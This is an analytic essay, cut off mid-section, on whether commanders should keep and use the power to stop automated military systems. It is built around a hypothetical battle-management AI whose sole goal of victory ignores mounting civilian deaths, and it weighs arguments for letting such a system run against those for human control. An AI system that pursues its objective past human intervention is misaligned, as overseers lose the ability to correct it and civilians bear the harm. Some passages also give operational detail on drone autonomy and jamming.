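# Human override of automated military decision systems when winning is the overriding objective

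## What it means to let a delegated military system run

Armed forces use automated systems to find targets, assign weapons to them, plan operations and warn of attack. Some of these systems only advise, while others have the authority to pursue an assigned goal. A commander who delegates a task to such a system can keep or give up some of the power to stop it. Governments, officers and scholars disagree about how much of that power to keep and when a commander should use it on a system that is winning.

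In a hypothetical case, an army corps gives a battle-management system (software that matches drones, artillery and aircraft to targets) the sole goal of defeating an enemy force that holds a river town. The system picks the targets and orders the strikes, while the corps commander watches and can halt it. Ten hours into the operation, it estimates a 90 percent chance of victory by the next morning. Hospital reports and drone footage suggest about 200 civilian deaths, but the commander's staff had expected about 30 for the whole operation. The commander does not know why the toll is so high. The software may be mistaking civilian vehicles for military ones, or it may be hitting the intended enemy vehicles, which are parked beneath occupied flats.

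She can let the system continue, narrow its task (for instance, by closing the town centre to strikes), or stop it and return control of the battle to staff who have not run it for ten hours. The system estimates that narrowing its task would cut the chance of victory to 70 percent. She has no other estimate to compare with this, and nobody has estimated the chance of victory if she stops the system.

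### Delegation, objectives and limits

Delegation here means giving an automated system an objective and the authority to choose military actions, either formally or in practice. Commonly, a decision-support system recommends a target or course of action and a person formally decides. But if staff approve every recommendation without reading it, the software is choosing in practice. A system with either kind of authority is a delegated decision system.

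How much a force delegates depends on its rules as well as on the machine. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, from recognising a target to attacking it. But according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. A change of procedure could turn the same aircraft into a delegated decision system.

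An objective function is the quantity a system is built to maximise. Suppose the system in the river town compares plans by their probability of victory, P. It will choose a plan with P = 0.92 and 400 expected civilian deaths over one with P = 0.91 and 40, because P does not account for deaths. Designers could subtract a penalty for deaths, so that the system maximises P − λD, where D is the expected number of civilian deaths and λ is the weight given to each. The system would still accept more deaths for a large enough gain in P, and λ determines how large. Designers could instead impose a constraint, which is a limit the system may not cross even if doing so would raise the objective. The constraint D ≤ 50 rules out the plan with 400 deaths, whatever its P. Both remedies depend on the system's own estimate of D, which in the invented case may have been 30, within the limit.

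Limits of time and place are easier to check. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a system to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match its operators' intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions. Paul Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reads this as barring the fielding of autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

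An override is any human act that stops, reverses or replaces what the system is doing. Stopping the task in the river town would be an override, and so would narrowing it. Neither requires a malfunction. The Department of Defense's definition of an "unintended engagement" includes attacks whose collateral damage exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The deaths in the town could therefore fall under that definition, even though every vehicle hit was an enemy vehicle.

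### Consent, veto and no override

Systems differ in what happens when the person in charge does nothing. Under a consent rule, the system does not strike, because it needs a person's approval to act. Under a veto rule, it strikes unless a person stops it in time. If there is no override, objecting has the same result as doing nothing. Specialists in human supervision of machines have long called the first two "management by consent" and "management by exception". JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, favours consent wherever there is time for it. Having to approve keeps the operator engaged, which counters automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

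Public debate mostly describes a human as in, on or out of "the loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. These terms correspond to the ones used here roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Loop phrase | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent rule | No strike | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Veto rule | The strike goes ahead | Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system |
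| No override | The strike goes ahead, as it would over an objection | Human out of (or off) the loop | Autonomous weapon system without operator supervision |

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" fit only loosely here, partly because people differ on which process counts as the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for dropping both phrases, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the corps commander was in the loop when she approved the operation and has been on the loop for every strike since.

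A real strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 raises the same difficulty as the thought experiment. Outlook India (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators steered a drone to the station, where its onboard software apparently chose the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. Three civilians died. Ukrainian officials and specialists inferred the software's role from recovered wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it. If they are right, people chose the station and software chose what to hit there, so the attack could accurately be described as having a human either in or out of the loop.

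The phrases also set no standard for what the person must be able to do. As DiNapoli points out, someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) addresses this by counting a weapon as "fully autonomous" if its human supervisor's role is so limited that the weapon is effectively out of the loop. On that reading, a veto rule gives no override once there is too little time to use the veto, even if the manual provides for one.

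None of the three phrases has settled legal force. Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, rejects the common belief that US policy requires a human in the loop. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a veto rule can satisfy. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review that directive within 90 days, so the American categories may change. There is also no treaty that settles the terms. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that a UN conference in Geneva ended in November without binding rules, and that states agreed to work on a possible accord until 2028.

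### Four levels of decision

What a commander gives up by delegating, and what an override can still rescue, depends on the kind of decision.

Operators at a missile-defence battery have seconds to decide. The US Army's C-RAM gun automatically detects, tracks and fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator must certify the target before it fires, but a former operator quoted by DiNapoli thought that this approached the limits of human reaction. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone attacks incoming drones without approval for each intercept. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, argues that requiring approval during a mass attack can cause more deaths than it prevents. In practice, people make much of the decision earlier, when they choose the system's mode. A former Army air-defence officer explains in a paper for CNAS (2017) that the Patriot missile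 system has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps the operator in the loop, and a far more automated one. The US Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised systems from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that they defend sites, vehicles or vessels and attack only materiel, such as missiles and drones.

A target-recommending system leaves people anywhere from seconds to hours to decide. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses drone and camera feeds and, according to The Cipher Brief, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and allocate the munitions, so the consent rule is formally met. But 12,000 a week is about 71 an hour, day and night, and whether anyone weighs each one depends on how many analysts share the work and how many of those assets become candidates for a strike. Israel describes a longer chain for its own targeting.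 According to Outlook India's summary, analysts identify a target, authorised officers approve it and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Refusing a recommendation at this level does little harm, since the target will often still be there in an hour, but the person who approves one may not be exercising any judgment.

A campaign planner, which would choose where forces go and in what order over days, mostly does not exist yet. The company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and according to Just Security it is unclear where they would fall among the Pentagon's categories. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so software that only issued plans might fall outside it even if every unit in the field followed them. A commander has more time at this level and could spend an evening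 deciding whether to stop. But by then brigades have moved, fuel and ammunition have gone to particular roads, and someone still has to write a replacement plan. The river town falls between this level and the one below, because each strike takes minutes but the ten hours of strikes form a single operation that is hard to abandon halfway.

Nuclear warning and launch combine the worst features of the other levels. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, checking the warning and passing orders use up part of that time. A government cannot recall its own missiles after launch, so a human can override the decision only before then. In 2024 the White House barred federal agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" means the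 rule covers the warning as well as the order. DiNapoli cites the rule as evidence of how far the idea of a human in the loop has spread, but the phrase does not specify what the human must understand or how much time they must have.

The safer default depends on the level of command. If an air-defence system needs its operator's consent to fire, a rocket gets through when the link to the operator fails. But if missiles launch unless a president vetoes them, a failed link to the president would let them launch.

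### Having an override and using it

Debates about override often conflate the decision whether to build one into a system with the decision whether to use it. Ministers, procurement officials and engineers make the first decision, usually years ahead and with no particular battle in mind. A commander makes the second during a battle, based on whatever evidence is on the screen. The Department of Defense writes at length about the first. Operators need clear procedures to deactivate a system's functions, and a supervised weapon must let them end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department's guidance on when they should do so is limited to general duties of care, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

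Whether to build an override and whether to use it are separate questions. A general may insist that every such system have an override and still judge that the commander at the river town should let the system run, because stopping it at hour ten would prolong the fighting and kill more people. Another may think she should stop it but oppose building an override into the next system, expecting an enemy to exploit a commander's hesitation. Some strategists would deliberately remove the override as a commitment, giving up a government's later freedom to choose so that others believe its threat. Once an override exists, doing nothing is also a decision the commander must answer for.

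An override can also go unused. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft, one of them a British Tornado, according to Breaking Defense. The Army psychologist John Hawley gave this rate as 18 percent of engagements in his report for the Army Research Laboratory. The batteries had crews, but Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general who asked for the inquiry was worried by their "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated".

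Even an alert supervisor has to decide when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, under a proposed scheme in which aircraft would choose more of their own paths and controllers would manage the exceptions. They called it a dilemma, and the commander in the invented case faces a similar one. At hour two she might have seen 15 deaths, which matched her staff's estimate and gave her no reason to interrupt a system that was performing well. By hour ten she has strong evidence for interrupting it, but the 200 people are already dead.

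### Where the positions part

Some people would let the system finish. Others want a person to decide at each lethal or escalatory step, usually citing "meaningful human control", though people disagree about what that standard requires. A third group would rely on limits set before the operation begins. All three groups could agree on the facts of the river town and still disagree on four questions.

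People disagree about what an objective of winning leaves out and whether better design could put it back. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned as early as 1960 about machines that pursue a purpose their makers had stated badly. It is also disputed whether human intervention works, since the commander, at hour ten, with partial reports and a staff out of practice, might not choose in time or choose better than the software. The effect on the enemy is uncertain too, because a system that nobody can stop might deter an attack or might turn a false alarm into a war. Another open question is whether the commander's side can keep an override without too great a disadvantage if the force across the river runs a system that has none.

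## The case for letting the system run

Ten hours into the battle for the river town, a staff officer who wants the corps commander to leave the system alone could offer her an argument with three premises:

1. Losing the battle would be worse than the harm the system is doing.
2. The system is likelier to win the battle than people are.
3. Interrupting the system would lower the chance of winning.

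Therefore she should not interrupt it.

Someone can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the commander is not choosing between certain victory and certain defeat. By the system's own estimate, narrowing its task would cut her chance of winning from 90 percent to 70. Running on is the better choice only if

(p₁ − p₂) × L > H₁ − H₂

where p₁ is the chance of victory if the system runs on, p₂ is the chance if she intervenes, L is the harm that defeat would do, and H₁ and H₂ are the harm still to come from the fighting in each case. The 200 people already dead appear on neither side, although their deaths are evidence about H₁. If running on would kill 150 more civilians than narrowing the task, defeat has to be worse than 750 deaths (150 ÷ 0.2) before the extra 20 points are worth having.

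A defender of the system can repair the argument with a stronger premise about defeat, namely that losing would be so bad that even a modest gain in the chance of victory outweighs the extra harm. This premise is the hardest to support. The premises about speed and interruption have more evidence, much of it from Ukraine.

### Saturation and jamming

Requiring human approval does the most harm in air defence. If 60 attack drones reach a city within two minutes, and an operator needs five seconds to look at each one and approve a shot, she can approve only 24 shots before the last drone arrives. With a second operator, 12 drones would still not be fired at, even if neither operator made a mistake. Faster drones leave even less time. *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in October that Russia's jet-powered models were getting past nearly half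 of Ukraine's air defences.

Ukraine's air defence includes cheap interceptor drones. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an article from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that they succeed up to 95 percent of the time with AI assistance and account for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills. AI assistance does not necessarily mean that the interceptor picks its own target. The article also reports that defence ministry rules require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, but The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus interceptor as needing no approval for each intercept. The interceptors' record is evidence for dropping the human approval requirement in air defence if they work as The Cipher Brief describes, but if crews follow the ministry's rule, it is evidence for using fast machines with human approval.

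For systems that recommend targets, the argument from speed is about volume. US Central Command claimed that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran in early 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* credits AI-assisted systems with part of that tempo. A staff working by hand would probably struggle to keep up. But the number of targets struck does not show that the software was needed to win, which is the overriding objective assumed here.

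Jamming also supports the premise about interruption, because a person can stop a distant weapon only through a link that the enemy can attack. *Without GPS and constant communication*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, names electronic warfare as one of the main reasons for developing autonomous systems. Under a strict consent rule, a drone that loses contact before its operator approves an attack has to abandon it.

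The most common remedy for jamming is a modest function called "target lock", which many Ukrainian drones now have, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds and marks the target on the video feed, and the software keeps tracking it through the last seconds of flight if Russian jamming cuts the connection. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that pilots often lose the signal just before impact. Pilots still choose the target, but they give up the chance to call off the attack in those last seconds, for example if a civilian car pulls up alongside.

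Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser on electronic warfare, says that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block Russian Shahed attack drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio control. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that autonomous Shaheds still get through. An attacker therefore gains an advantage by giving up the link to its drones. Links can also fail for reasons other than jamming. In November 2026, The Kyiv Independent's *'Over 30 killed'* reported that unexplained restrictions on Starshield, a satellite communications service, threatened Ukraine's strikes on targets 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front.

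Fibre-optic drones, however, avoid jamming while keeping the operator connected, because their signal travels through a trailing cable instead of by radio. They now make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The pilot can turn the drone away at any point before impact. But the cable limits the drone's range, so it can't be used for a strike 200 kilometres away. Yet an expert whom UNN interviewed was most wary of autonomy at that distance, because a system error on the way could make the drone a threat to friendly troops or civilians. An operator can't recall the drone if it has also lost its link.

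None of this transfers easily to the river town, where the corps commander's link works and she has minutes to think about each strike and hours to think about the operation. The staff officer can still reasonably argue that the system handles more information than the commander's staff can, and that a handover at hour ten would be clumsy, but an interceptor's success rate is not evidence for either point.

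### The lives of one's own soldiers

Proponents of autonomous weapons also argue that a government has an obligation to use technology that can take its own soldiers out of danger.

Ukraine, for example, is short of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often operate at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some at 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. About 200,000 troops are absent without leave, and analysts estimate the overall shortfall at 300,000. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had been killed by the end of 2025. President Zelensky gave a figure of at least 55,000, with many more missing, according to The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff*. The wounded can wait 24 to 72 hours for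 evacuation, according to The Cipher Brief.

Drone operators have become targets themselves. A Russian drone organisation called Rubicon hunts them well behind the front, and accounts of the war often repeat that one brigade lost up to 70 percent of its operators in a week. That figure covers one very bad week in one location. It comes from the military analyst Rob Lee, who told RFE/RL that a brigade had reported the loss (*Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*). Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, has since given a much lower count for his own units, with 82 killed from September to November 2026 (UNIAN, *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record*, 2026). Pilots carried out 710,564 missions in that period, so about one died for every 8,700 missions. The count is Brovdi's own, and it leaves out the wounded and the drone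 crews of ordinary brigades.

These arguments make a good case for keeping soldiers away from the fighting, but a weaker one for removing the override. When Ukraine's armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025, people controlled them from safe locations. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. Remote control would bring most of the saving in operators' lives, because keeping the ability to override a drone puts a pilot in Lviv at little extra risk.

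Autonomy also protects drone operators. Rubicon finds them partly by tracing radio signals, and a drone that needs no radio link leaves fewer signals to trace. At short range, a fibre-optic cable gives much the same protection.

The commander should also weigh soldiers' lives. If her staff would lose more troops than the system in the hours after a handover, those deaths count towards H₂, the harm that follows from intervening. She may be right to let the system run to protect her troops, but she would need an estimate of those losses, which nobody has given her.

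### Arkin's argument from better conduct

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, defends autonomy as a way to protect civilians. He argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. Designers can leave out the anger and fear that push soldiers towards crimes. Future sensors may detect more than soldiers can, and software can combine reports from many sources faster than they can.

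Arkin also thought that robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He cited the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, probably in part because of this tendency. Finally, a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their misconduct, and its presence might deter some of it.

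His evidence about soldiers included a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of the soldiers and marines reported mistreating non-combatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

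These poor figures make Arkin's standard easier to reach than one might expect, but they are only half of the comparison. For the other half, Arkin had a prototype that his laboratory had tested in simulation, and he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. Three years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he still thought the goal attainable, "but not soon and not easily". The unsolved problems he listed included telling targets apart on the spot and recognising people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded.

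The staff officer in the river town can use little of this argument. Arkin was designing robots with the laws of war built in as limits, and he wanted them to save civilians "ideally without erosion of mission performance". The corps's system does not act out of revenge, but its only goal is victory, so it has no reason to hold fire in uncertain cases unless doing so helps it win. Arkin also recommended using his robots in narrow, bounded situations as "adjuncts to human warfighters". He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, and he said a human must always bear responsibility.

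If his prediction did come true and the system made unlawful strikes half as often as soldiers do, that would be a strong reason to field it. But it would not settle what the commander should do at hour ten, because she now knows something about this operation that the average doesn't reflect.

Even when a system has a good record, a death toll far above the estimate can greatly raise the chance that the current operation has gone wrong. Suppose the system goes badly wrong in 2 percent of operations, and that such a toll occurs in half of those operations and in 1 percent of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 operations, 200 go wrong and 100 of those produce such a toll, while 9,800 are sound and 98 of those produce it. A commander who sees such a toll should therefore put the chance that the operation has gone badly wrong at 100 in 198, or about half.

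Software errors can also spread more widely than soldiers' errors. If an exhausted platoon mistakes civilian vans for troop carriers, the platoon beside it may not, but a battle-management system that makes the same mistake may repeat it through every drone it directs until someone intervenes. A system's good record can also become outdated. Some systems keep learning after deployment, and Homeland Security News Wire warns that their certification may become uncertain once they meet conditions absent from testing, including data that an enemy has deliberately distorted.

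Arkin suggested that robots should watch soldiers because a robot does not share the weaknesses of the people it observes. A human supervisor can likewise watch a machine without sharing its weaknesses. The record of the Patriot crews in 2003 gives reason to doubt that a supervisor would step in at the right moment, though that is an empirical question.

Other critics would object to the system even if it performed excellently on average. In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviewed two rounds of the debate between Arkin and his critics. He conceded that the theoretical case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but he thought it strong enough to support a ban.

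### Kriegsraison and the Hostages judgment

The premise that defeat would be worse than the harm can be legitimate. Under the rule of proportionality, commanders already have to weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against the expected military advantage. A commander who decides that the enemy vehicles under the flats are important enough to hit may be acting lawfully, even though she knows that residents will die. The premise becomes a different claim if she knows the system is hitting civilian vehicles and the staff officer answers that victory matters more.

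Nineteenth-century German jurists had a doctrine for this called Kriegsraison. It was named after the maxim "Kriegsraison geht vor Kriegsmanier", which means roughly that the necessities of war come before the rules of war. Carl Lueder, one of the doctrine's best-known defenders, held that a commander could set the rules aside when nothing else would achieve the purpose of the war or save him from extreme danger.

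Kriegsraison, the doctrine that military necessity overrides the laws of war, has two defects. Whoever pleads necessity also judges it, and the rules stop applying exactly when obeying them would be a disadvantage. The doctrine also counts necessity twice, since the drafters of the rules had already allowed for it where they meant to. The Hague Regulations of 1907, for example, forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it, but their ban on collective punishment has no such exception.

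An American military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine that military necessity can override the laws of war in its February 1948 judgment. The defendants were Field Marshal Wilhelm List and other senior German officers, charged mainly with reprisal killings of civilians in occupied Greece, Yugoslavia and Albania, and with the destruction of property in Norway. The officers had treated necessity as a complete justification and as something they could judge for themselves. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) records that the judges defined necessity broadly, as allowing whatever force will make the enemy submit with the least loss of time, life and money, but only "subject to the laws of war". They held that a commander must follow the rules "even if it results in the loss of a battle or even a war".

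The tribunal also considered List's alternatives. He had too few troops to control the territory, and the high command had refused him more and demanded harsher measures. The judges accepted this but still found his duty clear. If lawful measures failed, he could limit his operations or withdraw from part or all of the country. The corps commander has a similar but much easier choice, because she would still have a 70 percent chance of winning if she narrowed the task.

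The tribunal applied harsher rules than today's. It accepted that an occupier could shoot hostages as a last resort, which the Geneva Conventions outlawed the following year. But the principle that necessity cannot justify breaking the rules did not depend on its view of hostages, and remains the ordinary reading of the law.

Part of the judgment helps the staff officer. General Lothar Rendulic ordered the destruction of almost every building, road and port installation in the Norwegian province of Finnmark as his army retreated in 1944, because he expected a Russian pursuit, which never came on the scale he feared. The tribunal acquitted him on this charge because he could honestly have concluded, from what he knew at the time, that the destruction was urgently necessary. By the same reasoning, a commander who lets the system run and turns out to be wrong is not a criminal for that reason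 alone.

The corps commander should be careful about relying on Rendulic, though. The rule on property contains its own exception for necessity, and the judges were describing a man who had weighed the factors and possibilities open to him. They were much harder on commanders who did not inform themselves. They held that an army commander could not ordinarily deny knowledge of the reports that reached his headquarters, and that a general whose reports were plainly inadequate had to demand better ones. They set out that second duty for commanders of occupied territory, whose responsibilities are wider than those of an officer fighting a battle. Still, the corps commander has her reports, and it would be difficult to call her judgment honest if she let the strikes go on without trying to find out why the toll is so high.

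### Supreme emergency

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer also rejected the idea that necessity routinely overrides the rules, but he allowed an exception in the worst case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he called this case a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill, and set two conditions for it. The danger must be close and of an exceptional kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a people. An ordinary defeat, such as the loss of a province or the fall of a government, does not meet the second condition, however close it is.

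Walzer's main example was the British bombing of German cities. For a time after France fell in 1940, Britain faced Nazi Germany without a major ally and could strike back only with bombers, which were too inaccurate to hit much that was smaller than a city. Walzer thought attacks on civilians might have been defensible then, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and defeat was no longer close. Most of the bombing's victims died after that point. He also held that leaders who order such killing do wrong and bear guilt for it, even during the emergency.

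Many philosophers find Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies too permissive. C. A. J. Coady has asked why a state should have such an exemption when a stateless people facing destruction would not, and thinks it better to have none. But even if Walzer is right, his exception is a poor argument for letting a system run without human override. Supreme emergencies end, and Britain's leaders kept bombing cities for years after theirs was over. A system with the sole goal of winning would also carry on, because its goal would stay the same when the danger receded. A government that relied on the exception would need someone able to stop the system when the exception no longer applied.

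The closest legal parallel to the exception Walzer allows is the International Court of Justice's July 1996 advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven opposing judges voted against it because they thought the law already prohibited nuclear weapons without exception.

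The court declined to answer the question in that paragraph, though governments sometimes read it as permission. The court also said that states must never make civilians the object of attack, and it held unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons should be compatible with humanitarian law. The question it left open therefore concerns only nuclear weapons and the survival of a state, and the opinion is not legally binding. It may bear on a president's decision about nuclear use, but it does not support an officer who wants to take a town. Automatic nuclear retaliation also raises separate problems of deterrence.

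### What the battle is for

Arkin opens his 2010 paper by quoting Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, on war's underlying tendency to destroy the adversary. But in *On War* (1832), Clausewitz also argued that a government fights for a political aim, that the aim should determine how much effort it makes, and that it should give up the aim and make peace when the sacrifices exceed what the aim is worth.

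On this view, L in the inequality has no fixed value that anyone could determine from the battlefield. Losing the river town might open the road to the capital, or it might slightly weaken the government's position in talks due to start next week. In the second case, a few hundred civilian deaths could weaken that position more. The corps commander may not know which case she is in, but her government should, so she has reason to call the government before she accepts that defeat would be worse than anything the system is doing.

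States survive most of the battles they lose. Ukrainian forces held part of Russia's Kursk region from August 2024 and pulled out the following March, after the Russian drone unit Rubicon had cut their supply lines, according to RFE/RL. It was a serious defeat, but Ukraine went on fighting.

Ukraine is also the hardest case for anyone who thinks the exception should stay narrow, because its whole war may well be one for national survival. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that humanitarian law will always clash with this to some extent. This is plausible as a prediction, but using it as a justification would be Kriegsraison again. The defence ministry has not officially adopted that justification, since its rules prohibit fully autonomous operation.

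The best-known report of Ukrainian drones acting without human oversight comes from a drone engineer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that about two years ago ten AI-controlled "Terminator" quadcopters flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Crews who later inspected the area by drone found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody has confirmed his account. If it is accurate, Ukraine gave up the override for a result too small to affect its survival, even though the war as a whole might affect it.

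To use Walzer's exception, a commander would have to show that losing the battle would soon cause a catastrophe of the kind Walzer described, that no lawful course would prevent it, and that letting the system run probably would. Very few battles could meet that test. The air-defence crew facing 60 drones does not need the exception, because shooting down an attack drone breaks no rule. The corps commander would need it only if the strikes in the town were unlawful, and she could not meet the test because she has a 70 percent chance of winning by other means.

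## The case for a human decision at each lethal or escalatory step

The corps commander's legal adviser could reply to the staff officer, without disputing any of the figures, that a person must make each decision to kill people or widen a war, however well the system is performing. He would appeal to the standard of "meaningful human control", which dates from 2013 and requires that people understand and direct a use of force and be able to stop it.

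### From Article 36 to the present wordings

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British NGO that works on the law of weapons. In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the evidence of its own sensors without asking anyone. It added that this would be entirely legal if the controlling software assessed the rules properly. The promise and the note were compatible, because somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, and that could count as human control.

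Article 36 therefore tried to define control. An operator would need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's effects. The operator would have to start the attack with a positive action, and the people responsible would answer for the outcome. These requirements would have to apply to "individual attacks".

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) gave a different list: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely human judgement with the potential to intervene, and a framework of accountability. People needed to be able to intervene because information goes out of date. People enter and leave an area, and a commander's own intentions may change once the system is running. In equally complex surroundings, a system that runs for longer or over a larger area is therefore under less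 control.

Article 36 deliberately used the word "meaningful" as a placeholder. It started from the premises that force without any human control is unacceptable, and that someone who presses a button on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not in control. States were supposed to negotiate what lay between. But many people dropped the words "individual attacks" when they adopted the phrase. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the shortened phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. The corps commander has the first kind of control because she can halt the whole system, but she has not decided on any of the strikes.

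Governments have mostly preferred looser wording. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), quotes a 2022 statement in which 70 states called for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement" by humans. Britain now objects to systems that attack without "context-appropriate human involvement". UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* welcomes this formula for drawing a line but criticises its lack of detail. The United States rejects the standard of meaningful human control.

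### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology tried to supply the missing theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, began with an account of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a phobia or a powerful drug causes an action without controlling it in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon and the people around it as one such process, and set two necessary conditions for control:

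- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may hold him or her responsible for them.

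A system can fail the tracking condition even when it gives right answers, because it can give them for the wrong reasons. Researchers trained software to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting system that learned to recognise troop carriers by the muddy tracks around them could pass its tests and then fire on farm vehicles.

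On its own, the system in the river town fails the tracking condition because its goal leaves out civilian deaths. But the process also includes people, so a commander who watches the death toll and acts on it can supply the missing response. If she resolves never to intervene, the process stops responding to her reasons, even though the switch still works.

Tracing can fail even when no one means to misuse the system. Suppose its programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the software. No single person then both understands the system's weaknesses and accepts responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as a loss of control.

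However, neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think today's systems would fail if they started attacks unsupervised in a complicated environment, but they leave open that highly autonomous weapons could remain under control with better technology and training and the right kind of operation. Control also does not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law, in order to make an unlawful attack, meets both conditions. The legal adviser needs other arguments to show that a person should decide every time.

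### Legal judgement

One argument is that the law of war calls for judgements that depend on context. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian truck that is a lawful target only while an army is using it to take soldiers to the front. A person who steals weapons from a base loses protection from attack if he means to help the enemy, but not if he is stealing for himself. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to aim it. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying a bridge can change within a day.

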